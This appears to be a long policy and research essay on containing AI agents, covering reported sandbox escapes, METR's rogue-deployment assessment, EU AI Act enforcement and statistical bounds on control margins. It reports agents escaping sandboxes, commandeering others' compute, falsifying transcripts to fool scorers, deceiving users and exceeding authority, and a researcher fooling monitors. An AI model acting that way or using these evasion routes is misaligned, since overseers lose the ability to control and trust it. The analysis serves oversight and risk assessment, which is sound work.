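Monitoring also needs records that the agents can't change. Wijk and colleagues checked transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. The falsifications were all small and apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. In October METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, reported that two researchers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A monitor with such weaknesses may itself work only while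 agents are unable to exploit them.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because staff are expected to pause when they are unsure, managers are under less pressure to justify an expensive shutdown.

### What the public accounts leave out

The testers had removed safeguards that ordinary users' agents have. OpenAI later found that running the model with ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its cases. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would behave this way.

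The agents were also trying to pass tests, and Anthropic states that none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. Still, OpenAI's agents found computing power that other people were paying for, kept access to it and divided up the work, as a replicating agent would need to. They did not have to move a large file of weights or survive for long while people hunted them, so the incidents did not test those parts of replication.

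Nobody knows how many similar incidents there have been. Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that the company found them only while preparing material for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* adds that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI disclosed this only after Reuters made it public. In May, METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, including some sandbox escapes. The published incidents are a minimum, and most come from security tests, where companies have looked hardest.

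METR wants companies to log all such incidents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks the investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and a way to search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour. METR also thinks they should ask whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would address the cause. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

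The outside review of the Hugging Face incident was much smaller. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of events. That week did not include the earlier training incidents or the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove non-public information from the published findings. The reviewers took no payment and say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. Anthropic says the agreement runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets staff share confidential information.

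Both arrangements depend on the company's consent. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worry about trade secrets. Some secrecy is justified, since a full account could teach others how to repeat an attack. But companies also have an interest in how people classify these failures, because a supplier's setup error is less alarming than a model that can defeat a working sandbox. In July Anthropic described its own cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. By September it was also blaming the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

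### Whether software isolation is capability-contingent

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that AI agents can escape an isolated test environment. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but its agents got out through flaws unknown to anyone who could have fixed them. When staff repaired Artifactory, the agents soon found another way through. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a second OpenAI case, in which the company paused an unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to the software site GitHub. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) believe that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

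Cooperation made the agents more capable than any test of a single agent would have suggested. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Anyone who claims that a sandbox is robust should therefore state how many agents the claim covers and whether they can communicate.

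Sceptics can fairly reply that the other incidents don't support the claim. Irregular's tests had no working barrier to the internet, and AISI had chosen not to have one. No agent attacked AISI's inner sandbox, so the fact that it held is not evidence of its strength. Some experts told CNBC that the coverage had been too dramatic, because the testers had instructed the models to look for weaknesses and the models had found one.

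That last objection is weaker when applied to OpenAI. The instructions and the missing safeguards help to explain why the agents tried to get out, but a containment control should hold whatever the reason for the attempt, and OpenAI's sandbox did not.

A better defence of software isolation is that OpenAI's sandbox was a poor example of it. Many of its agents shared access to a large general-purpose program with an internet connection. The sandbox's protection depended on how hard that program's flaws were to find, as it does with other large programs. A sandbox whose only exit is a small, formally checked interface would not depend on this, but no agent in these incidents faced one.

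A planner should treat any sandbox with a large shared service at its edge as a control that depends on AI weakness, and assume that the best current agents can already defeat it. Whether they can defeat narrower designs is an open question. OpenAI says it now continuously uses its own models to attack its isolation. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only agents roughly as capable as the attacking models.

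## Laws, provider duties and human investigation

When OpenAI's sandbox failed, staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face could act directly because they controlled the machines involved. If an agent runs on somebody else's machines, stopping it may require a law that obliges the owner to act. Laws can bind the people and companies the agent needs, such as hosting companies, banks and its developer, but not the agent itself.

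### From duty to reversal

Suppose an agent rents ten servers from a hosting company under a false name, with money it obtained by fraud. The law can stop it only if every step in this table works.

| Step | What has to happen | How the agent's skill could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The law obliges the hosting company to obey court orders | It doesn't |
| Detection | A victim complains, and investigators trace the money to the servers | The agent may hide the connection |
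| Authority to act | A judge orders the company to switch off the servers | The agent may plant false evidence |
| Penalty | The company expects a fine if it ignores the order | It doesn't |
| Reversal | Staff switch off the servers | The agent may already have copies elsewhere |

The hosting company only has to obey the order, which doesn't require outwitting the agent. Detection depends much more on the agent's skill. If a better agent reduces the chance of detection from 90% to 20%, the whole process can work at most 20% of the time, however strict the law is.

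Some kinds of detection work better than others against a skilled agent. A fraud victim will usually notice missing money however clever the thief was, and the victim's bank has its own record of the payment. An agent that earned its money from honest freelance work would have no victim to report it, so investigators would have to find it some other way.

### What METR found inside four companies

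METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, provides the most detailed public evidence on whether people could catch and stop a company's own agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

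METR investigated whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

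The evidence on means was uneven. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions. As for motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

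To study opportunity, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors were not reading the researcher's notes, and METR thinks they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had. The models of the time had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so their plans would have been visible. METR therefore judged that these models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

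This finding involves both kinds of control. A company's investigators can question staff, examine records and turn off the machines, and an agent's skill does little to reduce those powers. But the expectation that investigators would find a large rogue deployment rested partly on the agents' poor stealth and their need to reason in writing, and later models may not have those weaknesses.

A simple formula separates the two parts. Let h be the chance that a rogue deployment stays hidden during an investigation, and s the chance that it survives an attempted shutdown once investigators have found it. Its overall chance of survival is h + (1 − h)s. If h is 5% and s is 1% (both invented), it survives about 6% of the time. If a stealthier agent raises h to 60%, it survives about 60% of the time, even though the company is just as good at shutting down what it finds.

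At least one of the weaknesses has probably lessened since March. OpenAI reported in September that its newest models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, which could make a plan harder for investigators to see. METR had expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

The finding about an active investigation also assumes that somebody has a reason to start one, and a small rogue deployment might never arouse suspicion. To rely less on suspicion, a company could regularly check the processor time its machines have used against its list of approved jobs, using meters that agents cannot alter. Agents need processors to run, so a large rogue deployment would show up as processor time that the approved jobs don't explain, even if it did nothing else to attract attention. A deployment that took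 1% of the processors assigned to a legitimate job could still escape notice, so the check would limit the size of a rogue deployment but not rule one out.

More generally, a human investigation could count as structurally robust over a stated range of capability if it meets these conditions:

- It starts on a schedule, or on a signal that the agent cannot suppress.
- Enough of the evidence comes from records that the agent cannot change.
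- The investigators already have authority to stop the machines.
- They answer to somebody who does not benefit from a reassuring result.

### Voluntary assessment and accountability

METR's assessment did not meet the last two conditions. METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and explains why.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and this was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could leave at any point before approving the release of its non-public information, and nobody would have announced its departure. The companies could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported the main claims were removed without a note.

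METR also held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with them. One reader of the summary thought that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

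The right to leave silently could make the industry look safer in published reports than it is. Suppose 20% of companies have serious problems, half of those leave before publication, and no other company does. Only about 11% of the companies in the published reports would then have serious problems. There is no sign that any company left this pilot, but its terms would have let a company leave without readers finding out.

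METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that they are wrong. But the next assessment depends on the same companies agreeing again, including any that expect a bad result. An accountable institution can insist on an answer and act on it.

Still, voluntary assessment gave METR better access than European regulators had at the time. By May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access to it. OpenAI had offered access to one of its models unprompted. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that once its enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos if needed.

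### What the European Commission can now do

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address. Through its AI Office, the Commission can now:

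- require documents and information from a model's developer;
- evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code;
- request measures to reduce a serious risk;
- request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The last three powers come from *Article 92* and *Article 93* in the Commission's online guide to the Act, which also allow for talks with the developer first. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks about such measures, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. Law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It adds that the AI Office prefers to begin with informal dialogue, and that developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before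 August 2025 into compliance.

Most of these powers do not require an official to be cleverer than an agent. For example, a developer that ignores a request for records risks a fine whatever its model can do. Evaluation is the exception, because a model could deliberately underperform for the Commission's experts, as it could for any other tester. The experts' findings would be more reliable if they also compared the test results with the company's records of what the model had done in actual use.

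The Act is weaker at reversing an escape. Withdrawing a model from the European market stops its sale there, but does not switch off an agent in an American data centre or delete copies on other people's machines. The Commission's powers work mainly by giving developers a reason to prevent escapes.

The AI Office first used its formal powers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent one set of information requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, covering safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

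The Commission then looked into the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached outside systems during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which of them affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments.

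So far, the Commission has relied heavily on companies to tell it what happened. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said both developers had reported their incidents before making them public. By early September, OpenAI had also sent the Commission a report about a German website that its agents had taken over in the spring. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* quotes Regnier as saying that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

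A duty to report incidents depends on the company's monitoring, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could reveal incidents that managers would prefer to keep quiet, but it would not help with an agent that nobody at the company had noticed.

### The research exemption

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the Act covers testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Some lawyers think the Act does not apply to the incidents because they happened during tests.

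By contrast, a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

That reading would let the Commission penalise an escape, but it is a poor basis for preventing one, because a duty that begins only when the model gets out can't oblige a developer to build a good sandbox beforehand. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the incidents instead as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act supports this, since it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that arise from development. This approach would do more for containment but is harder to reconcile with the wording of Article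 2(8).

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only for its own work, but argues that it mostly does. On this reading, the exemption in Article 2(8) applies only before any deployment, and putting a model to work inside the company counts as deployment. The Act would then probably cover the agents that METR assessed, at least where a company used them in the EU, but might not cover a model still in its first security tests.

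Article 2(6) separately exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. To find the exemption's limits, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from work aimed at a product. Training a model to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour would probably count as scientific research, but improving a company's methods for training its next product would not. The boundary is uncertain because some scientific research is done on a huge scale and a general discovery may later be used in a product.

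The Act's preamble provides an argument against Pistillo's conclusion. Under the preamble, the obligations for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that much of its internal research fits this description.

If the exemption covers the tests in which agents escaped, the legal control did not apply to those tests, and it would not have applied even if the agents had been much weaker. Legislators can close such a gap with clearer wording. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

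### Can officials be deceived?

An agent might falsify the records an investigator reads, or a company might present its safeguards too favourably. Several investigators are better than one, but they help much less if they all rely on the same evidence, as is also true of human approvers.

If three investigators each independently have a 20% chance of missing a rogue deployment, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if they all use one activity log, and the agent has a 10% chance of falsifying it convincingly, they will all miss the deployment about 10.7% of the time. Adding a fourth investigator reduces this only to about 10.1%. Giving one of the three a different source, such as a hosting company's bills or the electricity meter, would be better.

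Officials can also have powers that do not depend on judging what an agent produces. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Representative Ted Lieu's office, describes a proposed law called the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the US Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario" and order a company to shut down a model. The order would work the same way however capable the agent was, provided that the company still controlled the machines, but somebody would still have to recognise that the scenario had begun.

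The effect of a required evaluation also depends on whether a developer can release a model when the evaluator is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed US framework that would require an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, before a model's release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If developers released 20 models a year and CAISI had the staff to evaluate only 12, the other eight would be released without an evaluation.

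Reversing the default, so that no model could be released without CAISI's approval, would stop an overloaded agency from letting models through by accident, but it would also delay many harmless products. CAISI could still approve a dangerous model that had hidden its abilities during the evaluation, so this part of the control would continue to depend on AI weakness.

### Institutions are slower than agents

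More than four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident in July and the report that formal EU proceedings were planned. That pace may be reasonable for deciding whether a company broke the law, but it is too slow to stop an agent that is still running.

Deadlines for reporting incidents can also be too long. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers to report any loss of control of a model within 72 hours, even without evidence of harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In that time, a population of copies that doubled every two days would nearly triple, while one that doubled every six hours would grow about 4,000-fold.

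The people who make urgent decisions therefore have to be close to the machines and already have the authority to act. OpenAI's rule about pausing activity after its most severe alerts is an example. A regulator can require companies to have such a rule, check that they practise it, and penalise those that don't. The regulator's work can take months without weakening the control.

Governments can also occasionally move quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a rarely invoked authority to issue a suspension order to Anthropic. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators complained that the administration's approach to advanced models was ad hoc and unpredictable. Their complaint was fair, because companies cannot prepare for rules they don't know about. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) describes the administration's framework for reviewing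 models before release as voluntary, so the US government had an emergency power without an accompanying routine duty.

### Copies can cross borders

In the Palisade study, a chain of copies reached four countries in under three hours. The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that sell models in Europe, but a developer may have no control over copies on other people's machines.

Suppose copies of an AI are running in six countries, and the authorities in each have an independent 90% chance of removing every copy there within a month. The chance that all six succeed is only 53%, and one surviving copy might be enough for the AI to spread again. Better cooperation between countries would improve these odds, but copies could still survive in a single country with weak enforcement.

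Redundancy and independence don't solve this problem. Institutions are much more dependable while the agent is still on its developer's machines, or while it needs large amounts of computing power from companies that regulators can reach. Anyone who calls an institution structurally robust should therefore say whether that includes robustness against escaped copies, which few institutions could honestly claim.

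### Companies can weaken their own oversight

Monitoring costs money and slows down work, so a developer under commercial pressure may cut it back. Fines may not be enough to prevent this. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine under the AI Act would be €600 million. If the company thought it had a 5% chance of being fined that much, the expected cost would be €30 million. It would then have a financial incentive to drop safeguards that cost €100 million, unless it also feared losing the European market or being blamed for a disaster.

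Inspectors make such cuts harder to hide, as long as they stay independent. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, report every year on whether AI auditors were still independent of the companies they audit. A company would also find it harder to weaken a safeguard quietly if any change required an outsider's consent.

Regulators also come under pressure. Bloomberg notes that the planned EU investigations could increase tensions with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the Commission dropped a sound case to avoid a trade dispute, the control would have failed even though no agent had deceived anyone. A planner who relies on a regulator should include this possibility when estimating how often the regulator will fail. It may well add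 more to that estimate than the risk of deception by current agents.

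## How large the margin is when a test is run

Until a stronger control exists, a planner may have to rely on one that works only because agents fail at something. The risk depends on the safety margin, which is the distance between what agents can do now and what they would need to do to defeat the control. A planner can measure this margin in success rate, task difficulty, cost or time. A test that an agent fails gives a first estimate of the success rate, but that estimate needs several corrections before it is very useful.

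### What a run of failures rules out

If an agent passes a check with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual way to put an upper bound on p is to find the success rate at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out |
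|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

From about 30 attempts onwards, 3/n closely approximates the bound. These bounds aren't best guesses. An agent that has failed ten times may have no chance of succeeding, but ten failures are too few to show that.

Small samples are common because long agent tasks are expensive to run. *VAST* (2026), which describes a way to build multi-step security tests, warns that no successes in four attempts on a hard task could reflect the small sample, a tight budget or an unclear task. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, AISI's testing software normally ends a test once its estimate of the success rate is precise enough, but it requires more data when that estimate is below 1%, because one rare success may be what the testers need to know about.

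The n in the formula should count only attempts that reached the check. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing information from earlier in a task because it had usually failed to obtain that information. If an agent attempts a replication task 100 times, reaches the identity check in only eight runs and fails it each time, the bound is 31%, not the 3% that counting all 100 runs would give.

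### How many attempts the agent gets

Repeated attempts make the bounds in the table less reassuring, since even a 1% success rate gives about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. If an agent fails 100 tests and then makes 100 real attempts, its chance of at least one success could be as high as 95%, by the same equation. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failed tests for every real attempt, or 30,000 tests in this case.

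Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate some rare events with fewer tests. A model that gives a harmless answer to a prompt may still have had a small chance of giving a harmful one, and researchers can often calculate that chance directly. The researchers measured it for a small set of prompts, took the ten highest values and extrapolated to a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method would be harder to apply to replication, because a long task involves thousands of choices and no single output counts as success.

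Applying the repetition formula to an average over many tasks is also risky. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that with repeated attempts the average can rise much more slowly than the formula predicts, because a few very hard tasks keep it low. Suppose an agent has a 20% success rate on half of its tasks and 0.1% on the rest, an average of about 10%. If every task had a 10% success rate, 50 attempts at each would solve over 99% of them. With the actual mix, the agent would solve only about 52%. A planner therefore needs a success rate for the particular step that the control depends on.

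Reliability matters less for defeating a control than for ordinary work. *Bank-World* (2026) gave two models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. A Claude Opus model passed six tasks on all eight attempts, while a Gemini model did not pass any task all eight times. But Gemini passed 19 tasks at least once, compared with 17 for Opus, although a difference of two tasks could easily be chance. A bank would probably prefer Opus for ordinary work, but if it relied on the models failing, it would have slightly more reason to worry about Gemini.

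An agent can retry with almost no penalty when it works on something it already controls, such as software on a server it has rented, but not when a failure could get it locked out. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt leads to a permanent lockout. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and leads to a lockout with probability (1 − p)d; otherwise, the agent tries again. The odds are the same on every try, so the chance that the agent ever succeeds is p/(p + (1 − p)d).

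| Chance of lockout after a failure | Agent with a 1% success rate | Agent with a 10% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Succeeds eventually | Succeeds eventually |
| 1% | 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |
| 100% | 1% | 10% |

Noticing even one failure in ten therefore helps a lot against a weak agent, but much less against a moderately good one.

Retries are more useful when the agent can tell whether it has succeeded. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), letting models submit answers repeatedly raised average scores on five benchmarks by 6 to 17 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was 9 points without feedback and 25 when the models learned whether each answer was correct. An agent gets this kind of help from a sign-up form that explains why it rejected an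 application, but not from a bank that replies a week later without giving reasons.

### Combining the stages

An agent that passes each of four stages 60% of the time completes all four about 13% of the time if the stages are independent (0.6^4), and 60% of the time if the same runs pass every stage. If testers have not run the whole sequence, this gap could matter more than any error in measuring the individual stages.

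The uncertainty is much smaller if one stage is nearly impossible. An agent that passes three stages 90% of the time and the fourth 1% of the time completes the sequence about 0.7% of the time if the stages are independent, and at most 1% of the time if they are not. Making the agent perfect at the three easy stages would raise the 0.7% only to 1%, while raising its pass rate on the hard stage to 50% would bring the total to about 36%. Most of the testing effort should therefore go to the hardest stage.

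But if the agent can bypass that stage with a method that works 40% of the time, its overall chance of success rises from 0.7% to about 30%, and almost all of the margin disappears.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested how much alternative routes matter. They divided ten tasks into stages, measured the success rate at each stage over 100 runs, and multiplied these rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task. They then compared each estimate with the true rate from 100 runs of the whole task. When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every stage in order, the estimates were good, and only one true rate was outside its confidence interval. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were consistently too low, and seven of the ten true rates were outside their intervals. The agents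 had reached correct answers in ways that the list of stages didn't cover. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks that suited a fixed sequence, so the error could well be larger for replication, which offers more routes.

### What a failure costs the agent

Repeated attempts at a sequence of stages are more dangerous when a failure doesn't wipe out earlier progress. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing each of four stages and can make 100 attempts in total, each at a single stage. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about 0.06%. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is about 74%.

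In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to a 2024 self-proliferation test. Two early Gemini models had each failed all ten attempts at every stage of a four-stage task. These results imply, with 97.5% confidence, that the risk is at most 1% for up to 169 real attempts if each failure erases the agent's progress, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

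Replication is probably closer to the case where progress is kept, because an agent that fails to install a copy usually still has the server it rented. A defender who detects a failure can change this by removing everything the agent has gained. For example, a cloud company can close the account, delete the server and block the payment method, which sends the agent back several stages instead of one.

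The calculation of 169 attempts assumes that there is no other route, that the agent doesn't improve between attempts, and that its chance of success at each stage is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that test results alone cannot confirm these assumptions. If all the attempts share a hidden cause of success, such as a flaw present on some networks but not others, the bound no longer holds.

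### How much better the agent could have done

These figures describe the agent the testers built, not the best agent someone could build from the same model. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, including its instructions and tools, and raised the model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised one needed.

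Using fewer tokens reduces the margin even if the success rate stays the same, because the agent can make nearly eight attempts with the tokens that one would otherwise use. Eight independent attempts at 25% would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. The gain across UK AISI's tasks would be smaller, because the 25% is an average over easy and hard tasks.

A planner can't account for a better scaffold by adding 10 points to a score of zero. The scaffold might make no difference if the model doesn't understand the task at all, or it might supply the one thing that was missing. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting one type of software flaw rose from 5% to 71% when other researchers gave it a new scaffold. Ten failures in ten attempts with the old scaffold would have given an upper bound of 26%, but that bound covers only repeats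 of the same test.

Test results also depend on how much computing power the models can use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. On a simulated corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a failure at two million would have been almost no evidence about whether the models could do that task.

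A larger token budget doesn't always raise scores by much. McFadyen and colleagues found that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by about 12 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. Testers can check for this by plotting the score against the budget. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, though a different scaffold might still raise the score.

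### Partial progress

Two agents that never finish a task can have very different margins. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that on its 32-step simulated corporate network, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed all 32 steps in six out of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in three out of ten attempts.

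Step counts can also show how progress depends on computing power. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time computing power was multiplied by the same factor. If an agent completed 12 steps with 10 million tokens and 18 with 100 million (invented numbers), a planner might expect about 24 with a billion. Pass-or-fail scores would be zero at all three token counts, so the planner would not see this progress.

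The average number of steps completed can mislead, however. An agent with a 90% chance at each of 32 steps completes about nine of them on average and finishes 3.4% of its runs. An agent that always gets stuck at the tenth step also completes nine but never finishes. Ten runs of either would probably contain no success. Over 100 attempts, the agent that fails at random has about a 97% chance of finishing at least once, and the one that gets stuck still has no chance. Testers should record where each run stopped. Runs that end in many different places suggest that the agent could finish if given enough attempts, while runs that all end in the same place suggest a barrier that will keep stopping it until someone finds a way past it.

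Another measure of a near-miss is how much help the agent needs. In *VAST*, agents succeeded in 12 of 90 runs without guidance, 14 of 90 with a general hint, and 76 of 90 with a full guide to the procedure. They could usually carry out the steps but seldom worked them out on their own. A control that relies on this weakness has little margin if the missing instructions might appear online or if a later model could work them out.

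Turning the amount of help into a probability is harder. In one method that Højmark and colleagues examined, an expert repeatedly chooses the best of several actions the model suggests, and a formula lowers the estimated success rate according to how far down the list each choice was. The formula halves the estimate even when the expert takes the first suggestion, so an agent that needed no real help over ten steps would get an estimate of about 0.1%. The method underestimated the true rate on every task they tried. The amount of help is still useful for comparing agents, but a probability calculated from it this way is not a reliable estimate of the chance of success.

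### Differences between the test and the real task

Simulated tasks can make the margin look larger or smaller than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives examples of both. Some agents scored too well because they found the answers online or altered the software that graded them. Others scored badly on web tasks because pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated programs) blocked them before they could use the skill being tested.

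AISI's simulated networks probably overstate what agents could do against a company, because nobody defends the networks and the agent starts with access. But when AISI estimates how long a task its agents can complete, it caps the tokens and uses a simple scaffold, which understates their ability. These errors won't necessarily cancel out. It is better to list each difference between the test and real conditions, note which way it biases the result, and rerun the test without the differences that seem largest. For example, if removing pop-ups from a test raises the success rate from zero to 20%, the original failure mainly showed that the agent had trouble with pop-ups.

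### An invented example

Suppose 20 hosting companies rent out servers powerful enough to run a certain model, and each phones new customers before opening an account. An agent can apply once to each company. In tests, it failed all 60 simulated phone calls. Judging by other tests, if it did get a server, it would have a 70% chance of installing a working copy and a 50% chance of keeping that copy running for a month, or 35% for both. The planner will accept a 10% chance that a copy runs for a month.

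Sixty failures leave an upper bound of 4.9% on the agent's chance of passing a call. Because the testers used a basic scaffold, the planner makes a judgement to double the bound to about 10% for the high estimate.

The planner bases the middle estimate on partial progress. In six of the 60 calls, the agent failed only at the last question. If one in ten such calls would succeed with a little luck, the agent's chance is about 1%. But the recordings suggest that all six failed because of the same awkward delay before the agent spoke, which trying again wouldn't fix, so the low estimate is 0.1%.

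| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passes one phone call | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Copy runs for a month, one company | 0.035% | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| Copy runs for a month, any of 20 companies | 0.7% | 7% | 51% |
| Same, allowing for a company that doesn't phone | 8% | 13% | 54% |

The last row allows for a 20% chance that the planner has missed a company that opens accounts without a call. All the figures assume that the attempts are independent, so a failure at one company has no effect at the others. If each failed attempt had a 10% chance of getting the agent blocked everywhere, the 51% would fall to about 25%.

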